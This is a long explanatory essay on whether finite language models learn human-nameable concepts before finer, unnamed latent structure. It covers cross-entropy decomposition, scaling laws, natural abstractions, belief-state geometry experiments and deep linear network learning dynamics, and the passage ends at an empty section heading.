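# Whether finite networks learn human-scale abstractions before finer latent structure

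## What the question asks and how prediction loss is divided

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on a large body of text using gradient descent, an algorithm that adjusts the network's numerical parameters a little at a time so that the tokens that really came next get higher probability. Nobody labels concepts such as dogs, sarcasm or the past tense in the text. If something inside the network comes to correspond to one of these concepts, it does so because the concept helps with prediction.

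Text also contains regularities that no reader has noticed, and a perfect predictor would need all of those that help predict the next token. Real networks are finite and their training stops well short of perfection, so they learn some regularities and not others. Do they first learn the concepts people use, and what would they gain by removing the remaining loss? Answering these questions requires a measure of prediction and a more precise definition of "finer" than the usual one.

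### The loss and its floor

In a hypothetical collection of text, the words "The dog buried its" are followed by "bone" half the time, "nose" a quarter of the time and "toy" a quarter. A network early in training assigns a probability of one half to "nose" and one quarter to each of the other two. Its penalty on each occasion is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that came up. In bits (logarithms to base 2), the penalty is 1 for "nose" and 2 for "bone" or "toy". The average penalty, weighted by how often each word occurs, is 1.75 bits. This average is the cross-entropy loss. Raising 2 to this power gives the perplexity, about 3.4, which is the uncertainty of an even choice among 3.4 words. A network with exactly the right probabilities would still have a loss of 1.5 bits, because the text itself varies. The other 0.25 bits come from the errors in this network's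 probabilities.

The same split holds for any predictor. Write $p(x \mid c)$ for the true probability of token $x$ after context $c$, and $q(x \mid c)$ for the network's. Since $-\log q = -\log p + \log (p/q)$, averaging over the text gives

$$L = H(p) + \mathbb{E}_c\left[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid c)\big)\right]$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the next token given its context, which depends only on the text, not the network. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(p/q)$ under the true probabilities. It is never negative and is zero only when $q$ and $p$ are the same. The identity is exact, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) emphasises, so the lowest possible loss, the loss optimum, is the entropy.

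That floor depends on how much context the predictor has. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write $H_n$ for the entropy of the next token given the $n$ tokens before it. As $n$ grows, $H_n$ can only fall or stay level.

Nobody can compute the entropy of real text directly, because nobody has the true probabilities. What researchers can do is train many networks and watch where the losses are heading. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 of them, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results to

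$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. $A/N^a$ is the gap between an ideal predictor and the best network of size $N$. $B/D^b$ is the further gap between that best network and the one that a single pass through $D$ tokens produces. Together the two gaps make up the reducible loss. The constants $A$ and $B$ set their sizes, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how fast they close. Hoffmann and colleagues found $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$, so halving the first gap takes nearly eight times the parameters, and halving the second takes about twelve times the text. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) still uses this form, with the same five fitted constants.

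$E$ is a fitted constant (1.69 for Hoffmann and colleagues), and the true entropy of text may lie below it. Hoffmann and colleagues read $E$ as that entropy and the other two terms as the divergence. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) states that this reading requires an infinitely large network of this type, with unlimited data, to be able to match the true distribution exactly. If it could not, $E$ would include both the entropy and the loss from structure that such networks never learn, and the fit could not separate the two.

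A second caution is that even a small reducible loss may contain important information. Henighan and colleagues trained networks to generate images, then adapted them to recognise the objects in photographs. Larger networks kept getting better at recognition even after the generative loss had nearly flattened out, and the researchers concluded that significant meaning may lie in the "last few bits". This evidence comes from images, and they could not yet extract a usable estimate of the entropy of language. The same could plausibly be true of text, though, because a distinction that reduces the loss by 5 bits at one token in 100,000 lowers the average loss by only 0.00005 bits, even if it is the distinction between a safe dose and a fatal one.

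### Latent variables, and what "finer" can mean

In the dog example, suppose the network is given the whole page. Half the pages are from picture books, where the dog always buries a bone, and half are from vets' columns, where "nose" and "toy" are equally likely. A predictor that can tell the two kinds of page apart has a loss of 0 bits on the picture books and 1 bit on the columns, which lowers its average loss from 1.5 bits to 0.5. Genre is a latent variable here because it helps to predict the text but is not written in it. It is also a human-scale abstraction, meaning a latent variable that people use and can name or recognise. Now suppose that finer latent structure, a faint pattern in the lengths of the preceding sentences that no language has a word for, determines whether the vet's dog buries its nose or its toy. A predictor that picks up this pattern removes the remaining 0.5 bits.

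The numbers are arbitrary, and with different ones, learning the nameless pattern could have reduced the loss more than learning the genre. How much a concept contributes to the decomposition of the loss does not depend on whether it has a name.

Most of what people think about is latent in the same sense. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction, points out in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that people infer trees, rocks and cars from the light that reaches their eyes and the vibrations that reach their ears. Atoms are latent variables too. A human concept can therefore refer to something very small, so "human-scale" describes who uses the concept, not the size of the object.

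"Finer" can describe several relations between a network's distinctions and people's. The mildest is subdivision. *Asking without Telling* (2020) describes a method that makes a simple classifier sort examples into its own subclasses, using the internal states of BERT and ELMo, two early language networks. Some subclasses matched familiar categories such as personhood. Others drew distinctions that the linguists' labels lacked. For instance, they separated large numbers from small ones, a distinction that people also make easily. Subdivision leaves the human category intact, since merging the subclasses of numbers recovers "number".

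A partition that cuts across human categories is more troublesome. In a reply under Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), a commenter, apparently the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagines an AI that has no notion of "easy to understand" and instead sorts problems by how susceptible they are to seven kinds of method. Each group would contain some problems that people find easy and some that they find hard, so no merging of the groups would recover the human concept.

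Finer structure can also consist of low-level mechanisms. Wentworth's example in *Alignment By Default* (2020) is a simulation of a forest that tracks every molecule. The simulation contains all the information about the trees, but no variable in it represents a tree, and finding the trees would take a lot of work. For text, the counterpart would be a model of whatever process produced the words, and Yudkowsky's argument about what a perfect predictor must represent concerns this kind of structure. In a subdivision, the human concept is an easy function of the network's variables. In the molecular model, it is a function that is hard to find, and with a cross-cutting partition there may be no such function.

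One person represents far less than humanity collectively knows. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their largest network on 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, news, code and encyclopaedia articles, which would take a person about eight thousand years to read at 250 words a minute without sleep. Such a network could represent the distinctions that seismologists, notaries and lacemakers make, more than any one person knows, without representing any that are new to humanity. An annotator who cannot name what a feature inside the network responds to may therefore just lack the relevant expertise. Human concepts also change over time. Wentworth remarks in *The Pointers Problem* that genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model of the world at all, and it is now taught in schools. A distinction counts as finer latent structure here only if it falls outside the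 concepts of every person, specialists included, which is much harder to establish than that one annotator doesn't recognise it.

### Rival expectations about the order

The argument that networks learn human concepts first starts from noise. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argues that the exact positions of the molecules in a tree make no difference to anything far away, because the motion of the air in between drowns out the signal. Only a short summary still matters at a distance, such as that there is a tree, what kind it is and roughly how tall. Wentworth calls a concept that captures everything relevant at a distance a natural abstraction. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that a wide variety of minds in the same environment will settle on much the same ones. A molecular simulation can do without the summary because it tracks every detail at every step. Networks can't track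 that much detail, so they should use the summaries. Wentworth notes that in networks of quite different designs, a single neuron, or one direction in the activity of a few, responds to trees.

This argument is strictly about what limited systems use, but it can be extended to the order in which they learn. If limited capacity makes the summaries attractive, the smallest and least-trained networks should rely on them most. The hypothesis then predicts that nameable concepts appear early, recur across architectures, account for most of the reduction in loss so far, and persist as the loss falls further. Those later reductions would mostly add detail of local interest.

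Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, have since proved a theorem in this spirit. Two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each may use any latent variable that accounts for all the dependence between the observations. Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever he uses, if and only if $X_1$ alone determines her variable and $X_2$ alone also determines it. The condition is necessary because Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent variable, and Alice's must be a function of his in both cases. For two sizeable portions of a gas at equilibrium, temperature is such a variable, because either portion reveals it and the portions are independent given the temperature. Some pairs of observations have no such variable. The theorem also holds in an approximate form. However, it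 assumes that the two reasoners already agree in their predictions, so it doesn't address training or which abstractions a network learns first.

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* gives about a 70% chance that systems built for prediction end up with a simple internal representation of human values. The 2024 post gives a 10 to 20% chance to the opposing view, which Wentworth attributes to Yudkowsky, that an AI's concepts will be alien to ours at least where it matters. The 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth's research programme, still looks to ordinary physical systems for evidence about abstraction. The reply beneath the 2024 post is less sweeping than the view Wentworth describes. The commenter would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but expects more divergence in concepts about action and the most in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend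 on the thinker's own internals. If that is right, whether networks learn human concepts may depend on the kind of concept.

Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, expects human-like concepts to be a stage that networks pass through, according to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019). Evan Hubinger warns that the post is his interpretation of Olah's views, though it followed long discussion with Olah. In this account, interpretability rises and falls as models grow stronger. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. With more capacity, the concepts become crisp. Olah had found InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. Around human-level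 performance, interpretability starts to fall again because the concepts, though still crisp, become increasingly alien.

Olah's curve therefore predicts that the match between a network's concepts and ours rises, peaks and then falls as prediction improves. The observation behind the curve comes from image models and supports only the rise, so the fall is conjecture. Hubinger suspects that the fall occurs because the curve assumes an unaided human judge, and that a human with AI assistance might find the stronger models just as readable. Those models would then remain interpretable, but their concepts would still be new to us. The location of the peak is also vague, because a network may reach human level in conversation and in next-token prediction at different stages.

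Under the remaining hypothesis, human concepts have no special standing. Gradient descent lowers average loss, and a distinction that reduces loss by $s$ bits on a fraction $f$ of tokens lowers the average by $f \times s$. Networks should therefore learn frequent and useful distinctions first, whether or not anyone has a word for them. For example, a network would learn an unnamed punctuation pattern that appears on every page before it learned sarcasm. Theories that divide a network's knowledge into discrete quanta make this prediction precise.

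Cagnetta and colleagues give some of the best evidence that statistics alone can govern learning. The correlation between two tokens falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$ with the distance $n$ between them, while the sampling noise in $P$ tokens of training text falls as $P^{-1/2}$. A network can use a token $n$ places back only once the correlation exceeds the noise, which takes an amount of text proportional to $n^{2\beta}$. Combining this with the rate $n^{-\gamma}$ at which longer context lowers the entropy, they predicted that the reducible loss falls as $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$. Networks they trained on short stories and on Wikipedia articles followed the prediction closely. The derivation doesn't use human concepts. But the theory orders structure by the distance it spans in the text, and both human-scale abstractions and finer structure can span long distances. The plot of a story, for example,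 is a human-scale abstraction that needs a long context.

Much of the easily found evidence fits all of these views. "Dog" is frequent in text because people care about dogs, so an early dog feature is expected under both Wentworth's view and a pure frequency account. Both could be true, with frequency setting the order of learning and human authorship making human concepts frequent. Separating them requires comparing concepts that people hold but seldom write about with common patterns that nobody has named. Wentworth and Olah disagree only about models that predict well, so evidence from early training cannot settle their disagreement.

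### Why the order matters

*The Pointers Problem* argues that human values are about latent variables in human models of the world. People care about other people, trees and cars themselves, not merely about their own impressions of them. Someone may want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, and may never find out. A developer who wants an AI system to serve that wish has to point the system to whatever in its own model corresponds to the friend and to happiness. If the system uses the human model, its predictions will reflect that model's errors. If it uses a better model, there may be no variables in it that correspond to the ones in the wish. Networks that learn human-scale concepts early and keep them would give the developer something to point to. If Olah's curve is right, a pointer that works in one network could fail in a stronger successor because the successor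 no longer has the concept.

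## What a perfect next-token predictor would have to represent

Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a line gives the product of two large primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer can pick the primes first and multiply them. A predictor reading from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict the primes, which is far harder than multiplying. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues, partly from this example, that the difficulty of predicting internet text does not level off at the intelligence of the people who wrote it.

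Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to produce. Scientists who write a results section record what happened, while a predictor has to work it out from the methods. An essayist can spend days on a paragraph that a network must predict with a fixed number of computing steps per token. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting a particular person's mistakes takes detailed knowledge of that person. In the most extreme case, someone makes up a string of random words that ends in "mongo". Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has perhaps read the speaker's entire social media history and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Its loss on that word would be 2.3 bits, compared with nearly 16 for a predictor that spread its guess evenly over 50,000 tokens.

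The line of primes shows that perfect prediction requires more computation than people can manage, but not that it requires a concept they lack, since prime factors are taught in school. The nonsense word "mongo" is better evidence for finer latent structure, because whatever makes it likely for this speaker probably has no name.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a more familiar example in a conversation with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, available as the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). On the last page of a detective novel, the detective announces the murderer's name. The author chose the culprit and could write clues to fit, but the reader has to infer the culprit from the clues. With eight equally plausible suspects, a predictor that ignored the plot would have a loss of 3 bits on the name, while one that had solved the case would have a loss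 near zero. Sutskever concludes that text is a "projection of the world" and that more accurate prediction gives a network a higher-resolution picture of it. But the variables that solve a detective novel are motives, alibis and lies, which the author put there for human readers to find. The example shows that skilful use of human-scale abstractions improves prediction, but it gives no reason to expect finer ones.

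### Which pasts a predictor can merge

A perfect predictor does not need to model everything about the process behind a text. It needs only what the text so far reveals and the text to come depends on. Computational mechanics, a theory that James Crutchfield and colleagues developed, makes this exact. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) traces it to methods for identifying chaos in turbulent fluids. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two pasts $c$ and $c'$ in the same class when

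$$P(\text{future} \mid c) = P(\text{future} \mid c') \quad \text{for every possible future.}$$

A causal state is a class of past texts that give the same probabilities for every possible continuation. Two partly written letters that differ only in whether the writer mentions rain belong to the same causal state if nothing that could follow depends on the rain. Most of what happens in the writer's brain also makes no difference to what follows, so a perfect predictor would not have to represent it.

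Shalizi and Crutchfield prove three results for processes whose statistics stay the same over time. First, causal states predict the future as well as the complete past does. Second, any other grouping of pasts that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory, because it can only subdivide the causal states. Third, any grouping that predicts equally well with the same memory is identical to the causal states, except in cases of probability zero. The causal state is a minimal sufficient statistic. It is sufficient because it keeps everything in the past that helps predict the future, and minimal because it can be computed from any other sufficient statistic.

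A perfect predictor must distinguish any two pasts that lead to different probabilities for later text, whether or not people have words for the difference. A human category that groups such pasts together loses information. If a human category makes no difference to any later text, a perfect predictor of minimal size would lack it. Such categories are probably rare, since people write about the things they have concepts for.

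The definition refers to the whole future because two pasts can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Suppose a predictor starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees 01. These must be the fixed 0 and the fixed 1, so the next token is the random bit. If it sees 10 instead, it may have seen the fixed 1 and a random 0, in which case the next token is 0, or a random 1 and the fixed 0, in which case the next token is 1. These two cases are equally likely, so the next token is a coin toss after either 01 or 10, and a predictor of that token alone could represent both pasts the same way. But if the next token turns out to be 1, the pasts become 011 and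 101. After 011 the next token is certain to be 0, while after 101 it is again a coin toss. A predictor that had represented 01 and 10 the same way could not tell 011 from 101.

This is why Shai and colleagues expect training on the next token to preserve distinctions that matter only later. The argument is strong for recurrent networks, which carry their memory forward in a single state. Shai and colleagues concede that the implication is much less obvious for transformers, the design behind most current language models, because transformers can access earlier tokens.

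### What a finer distinction is worth

Let $S$ be what a network already represents about the context, $Z$ a further distinction that it could draw from the context, and $X$ the next token. The lowest loss it can reach with $S$ alone is the conditional entropy $H(X \mid S)$. With both it is $H(X \mid S, Z)$. The value of the distinction is the difference,

$$H(X \mid S) - H(X \mid S, Z) = I(X; Z \mid S),$$

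which is the conditional mutual information between $Z$ and the next token. It is never negative, and it is zero when, given $S$, the probabilities of $X$ do not depend on $Z$. Putting a longer stretch of text in place of $X$ gives the total saving over that stretch, so a distinction that saves little on each token can still add up over a long document.

Suppose pages come in two equally common classes, and each page contains either the word "yes" or the word "no". The word is "yes" on 70% of pages in the first class and 30% in the second. Without information about the class, the predictor gives each word a probability of 50%, and its average loss is 1 bit. With that information, the average loss is 0.881 bits, a reduction of about 0.119. Now suppose the first class consists of two equal halves, in which "yes" has probabilities of 75% and 65%. Distinguishing the halves lowers the average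 loss within the first class from 0.881 to 0.873 bits. The loss on the second class doesn't change, so the average loss over all pages falls by about 0.004 bits, about one twenty-eighth of the reduction from distinguishing the classes.

A perfect predictor achieves both savings. A network that can represent only one two-way distinction does best with the coarse one. The next best option, which separates the 75% half from all the other pages, saves only 0.062 bits.

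The finer saving is so small because the value of a distinction grows roughly with the square of the shift it makes in the probabilities. If a split raises the probability $p$ of "yes" by $\delta$ in one half and lowers it by $\delta$ in the other, it saves about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\,p(1-p)\ln 2} \text{ bits.}$$

The coarse classes shift the probability by 20 percentage points and the halves shift it by 5, so telling the halves apart saves only about a fourteenth as much within the class. This difference favours human concepts only if they shift probabilities the most. If the two halves had been at 100% and 40%, which also average 70%, telling them apart would have saved an average of 0.198 bits over all pages, more than the coarse classes did.

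How much a distinction improves prediction also depends on what the network already represents. Take two random bits followed by a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Representing only one of the first two bits doesn't help predict the third, but adding the other then reduces the loss on the third by a full bit. A learner that added one distinction at a time, always choosing the one that reduced the loss most, would gain nothing on the third bit by starting with either.

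### Belief states in trained networks

Shai and colleagues tested whether trained networks represent what an optimal predictor needs. They generated their data from hidden Markov processes, which have a few hidden states. At each step, the process emits a token and randomly either stays in its current state or moves to another. An observer sees only the tokens. Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. The process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. Each state has a different most likely token, which it emits about 77% of the time.

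The best an observer can do is to maintain a belief state, a list $\eta$ of the probabilities of the hidden states, and to update it after each token $x$ by

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ gives, for each pair of states, the probability of moving from the first to the second while emitting $x$. The denominator rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. An observer who starts with a probability of one third on each state and sees an A updates to 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. If a B follows, the probabilities become roughly 36%, 59% and 5%. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about a single state, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

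Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next token of such sequences, without giving it the hidden states. It had four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, the running vector for each token to which each layer adds its output. They then fitted a linear probe, a regression from the network's internal activity to the true belief states. This revealed a plane in the 64-dimensional activity on which the points formed the predicted fractal. The fractal also appeared for inputs left out of the fit. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The match improved gradually during training, as the loss fell.

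Each point in this fractal is a belief that gives a degree of confidence in each of three simple states. Nobody has words for these beliefs, but they are only slightly finer structure than the states themselves, since anyone who has one can read off which state is most likely.

The Mess3 experiment also doesn't show whether the network was representing beliefs or only next-token probabilities. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that in this process a linear map converts beliefs into next-token probabilities and back. A network that represented only the next-token probabilities would therefore produce the same fractal.

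A second process in the 2024 experiments, the one that endlessly repeats two random bits and a third that depends on both, avoids this problem. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between beliefs in the network's activity closely matched distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched distances between next-token probabilities ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network had therefore kept distinctions that were irrelevant to the next token alone. These distinctions appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the activity of all the layers. That is consistent with the theory, because the last layer needs only the next-token probabilities. But joining the layers also gives the regression several times as many inputs, and Balcells and colleagues warn that a linear regression can appear to recover structure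 that a network doesn't encode.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found the same geometry in recurrent networks. The geometry's linear layout comes from training, and perfect prediction does not require it. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit process perfectly without a linear map of the beliefs.

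### Many hidden variables at once

A real text depends on many hidden variables, and a joint belief about all of them soon becomes too large for any network to represent. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five independent hidden processes whose outputs they combined into a single token. A joint belief about all five processes varies in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while five separate beliefs vary in 10. The networks used about 11 dimensions, even when they were wide enough for the full joint belief.

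The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that a network tracking the five processes separately would lose information. An unlikely token now suggests noise, so the observer should infer less from it about every process, which makes beliefs about the processes correlated. At every noise level, the networks still reached the ten-dimensional form within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when the noise was low, but when it was high they later expanded into more dimensions and predicted better.

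Of all the belief-state experiments, this one bears most directly on the order of learning. The networks learned a simple approximation first and added the correlations, which are harder to represent, only when reducing the loss further required them. This result supports the view that human concepts come first only to the extent that those concepts pick out nearly independent parts of the world. "Dog" and "past tense" plausibly do, but "sarcasm" is a less clear case because it depends on the speaker, the topic and the relationship all at once.

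*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to processes that respond to each other, as people in a conversation do. The transformers again held a separate belief about each process, and a linear probe recovered these beliefs almost perfectly ($R^2$ of at least 0.992). When the researchers replaced the belief about one process with a belief from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, so the network was using these beliefs to predict. This kind of editing did not work for some other processes.

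Two of their other results complicate any search for human-scale parts. They proved that any joint process can be written as two agents interacting, so describing a network in terms of agents does not show that agents produced the data. They also found that merging detailed observations into coarser ones can break the separation and force the network to use more dimensions.

### From toy processes to text

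Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six open language models already trained on ordinary data. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of which were newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data. A linear probe recovered the belief states with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, and changing the beliefs changed the predictions. In three of the four families of processes, beliefs can differ from next-token probabilities. There, the models' activity usually carried more information about the beliefs than next-token probabilities could supply. It is still unresolved whether this extra information affects later predictions.

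Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models predict nearly optimally after enough letters. Good prediction does not by itself show that a model tracks beliefs. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the six models, typically predicted about as well as a simple statistical model that uses the previous three to five letters. The models' internal activity often supported better predictions than the models made.

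In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a variable in prose rather than in letter sequences that contain no language. A language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its internal activity, at every token, along one of eight unrelated feature directions. The choice of direction moved around a ring, staying at each position for about 20 tokens. The position on the ring is the hidden variable, and it has no name in any language because the experiment created it. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer of 110 million parameters on the text alone.

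The transformer partly tracked the variable. A linear probe predicted the optimal belief with an $R^2$ of 0.49 and identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the model that generated the text. On the same documents, the $R^2$ was 0.41 for a control network trained on text that jumped between the eight directions in no fixed order, so most of the transformer's success came from recognising the directions and only a little from learning the ring. Its activity did still reflect the ring. When Jerpelea averaged that activity for each direction, the true order fitted a circle better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

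So a small network whose predictions are far from perfect can learn part of a latent variable that nobody has a word for. However, each token carried about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about this variable, which is comparable to the evidence for the coarse classes in the yes-or-no pages example.

Nobody knows the true hidden variables behind real text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Google's open model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose joint activity formed a triangle or a tetrahedron, as a belief about three or four states would. The search produced 13 candidates, and a language model labelled their corners, mostly with familiar grammatical and stylistic categories such as first, second and third person, or instructional and promotional writing. Taken alone, the labels suggest that the model's beliefs are about things people can name.

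In Levinson's other tests, however, the groups with the best evidence of carrying a belief were mostly the ones whose labels failed. In five of the 13 groups, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, as a real belief should. But in four of those five, a second language model could not reliably match new passages to the labelled corners. The labels may have been poor, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary. The result at least suggests that a plausible name for a feature is weak evidence that the name fits.

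### What the optimum leaves open

In the comments under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one critic objects that we can infer little about the loss a particular system can reach from the minimum of the loss function. A defender replies that the essay's argument depends only on the weaker claim that getting better at prediction still lowers the loss beyond human ability. Yudkowsky affirms a similar reading. On that reading the argument is sound, but it applies to almost any task, including chess and computing the digits of pi.

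The essay also infers that networks trained on a task different from, and harder than, being human would be unlikely to think as humans do. A commenter notes that only the difference between the tasks can support this inference, since a harder task need not require a different way of thinking. Even that support is limited, because two learners with different tasks could still begin with the same concepts if those concepts were very useful for both.

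The mathematics of optimal prediction also leaves out how much computation a prediction takes. Once the product of two primes appears in the text, it determines the primes, so their conditional entropy is zero and a perfect predictor incurs no loss on them, however long the factoring takes. A distinction that takes one multiplication to compute can have the same conditional mutual information with the future as one that takes a year. Epiplexity, a more recent measure, counts only the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract.

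How much a distinction improves prediction also doesn't determine when a network will learn it. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process with two random bits and a third that depends on both. Neither random bit helps predict the third until the network also uses the other, yet the transformer learned to use both.

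## Theories of which structure is learned first

Some theories of learning order analyse how gradient descent changes a network's parameters, and others analyse how much text is needed to distinguish a regularity from chance. Their predictions seem opposed. One group predicts that networks learn broad categories such as "animal" before narrow ones such as "canary". The other predicts that networks first learn word frequencies and relations between neighbouring words, and learn the most abstract variables last.

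### Broad categories first

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied a network simple enough to solve exactly. Its input $x$ identifies an item, such as a canary, and its target $y$ lists the item's properties, such as the ability to fly. The network predicts $y$ by multiplying $x$ by two weight matrices, $\hat{y} = W^2 W^1 x$, with no nonlinear step between them. Such a deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix could, but it learns differently.

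If the inputs are uncorrelated, all that the network can learn is in the matrix $\Sigma^{yx}$, which records how strongly each input goes with each property on average. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate patterns, or modes:

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u^\alpha v^{\alpha T}$$

In each mode, $v$ places the items along a dimension, $u$ lists the properties associated with it, and the singular value $s$ is the strength of that association.

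Suppose that training starts from small random weights and that each update is small enough to reflect the average over many examples. Each mode then grows independently of the others. Let $w$ be the weight that a mode has in each of the two matrices, so that the network's current strength for the mode is $a = w^2$. Gradient descent changes the weight in one matrix at a rate proportional to the weight in the other, multiplied by the remaining error. With $\tau$ as the unit of time, $\tau\, dw/dt = w(s - a)$, and therefore

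$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a).$$

The factor $a$ makes growth very slow while both weights are tiny, and the factor $s - a$ stops it once the mode is complete. Integrating from a small starting value $\epsilon$ to within $\epsilon$ of $s$ gives the learning time,

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s} \ln \frac{s}{\epsilon}.$$

A mode with twice the strength takes roughly half the time to learn. This order comes from having two layers, because with a single matrix the factor $a$ disappears and the learning time becomes $\tau \ln (s/\epsilon)$, which is almost the same for every mode.

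A small example, adapted from Saxe and colleagues, has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four can grow. The two animals can move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). Each item therefore has three properties, sharing two with the other member of its group and one with each item in the other group. For the split between animals and plants, an item's own count plus the count it shares within its group, minus the counts it shares with the two items in the other group, is $3 + 2 - 1 - 1 = 3$. The strength of the split is the square root of this sum, about 1.73. For the split between canary and salmon, the sum is $3 - 2 = 1$, so the strength is 1. The same holds for oak and rose. The strongest mode, with a strength of $\sqrt{7}$ or about 2.65, represents what all four items have in common.

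With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the network learns the properties all the items share by time $3.0\tau$, the difference between animals and plants by $4.3\tau$, and the two narrow splits by $6.9\tau$. For a while it can tell an animal from a plant but not a canary from a salmon, so it gives both animals a score of 0.5 for flying, since half the animals it has seen can fly. The salmon's score rises from 0 to 0.5 and returns to 0 only when the network learns to tell the two animals apart. Saxe and colleagues offer temporary errors like this as an explanation of why young children sometimes believe that worms have bones.

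### When the strongest split is not a human category

"Broad" here means accounting for more of the variation in the data. The squared strengths in the example are 7, 3, 1 and 1, so the split between animals and plants accounts for three times as much variation as either narrow split. Saxe and colleagues show that broad distinctions are the strongest when properties pass down a family tree and occasionally change along a branch, because close relatives then share more properties than distant ones. Biological species roughly fit this pattern, and human names for them follow the tree fairly well.

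The order of learning depends on the data. Suppose we add two properties that only the canary and the rose have, and two that only the salmon and the oak have. The split that puts the canary with the rose now has a strength of $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24, while the split between animals and plants stays at 1.73. The network would therefore learn the canary-rose split first, even though it cuts across human categories, and whether or not any language has a word for it. Real data contain such partitions too, and some have names. Saxe and colleagues give the example of male and female, which links animals and plants from distant parts of the tree.

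Even in a pure hierarchy, networks do not necessarily learn the top level first. If the categories at a middle level differ enough from one another, that level has the largest singular values, so networks learn it first. This could help explain why people name a picture "bird" more readily than "animal" or "robin".

A category can also be too small to learn at all. Suppose that a category consists of $K_o$ items that tend to have the same $K_f$ features, hidden among $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features in total. Within the category, each of these features appears with probability $p$, and elsewhere features appear with probability $q$. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

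$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

and show that the network does not learn the category if $\mathcal{C}$ is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of 1.26 and is learnable. One of 30 items and 30 features has a coherence of 0.71 and is lost in the noise, however long training lasts. Some finer structure may therefore be missing from a network because its data do not reveal it, even if the network has room to represent it.

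A linear network would never learn the three-bit process that transformers learned, because neither random bit alone is correlated with the third, which makes the relevant singular values zero. The theory therefore can't explain real networks unless it includes statistics that involve several inputs at once.

### Simple statistics first

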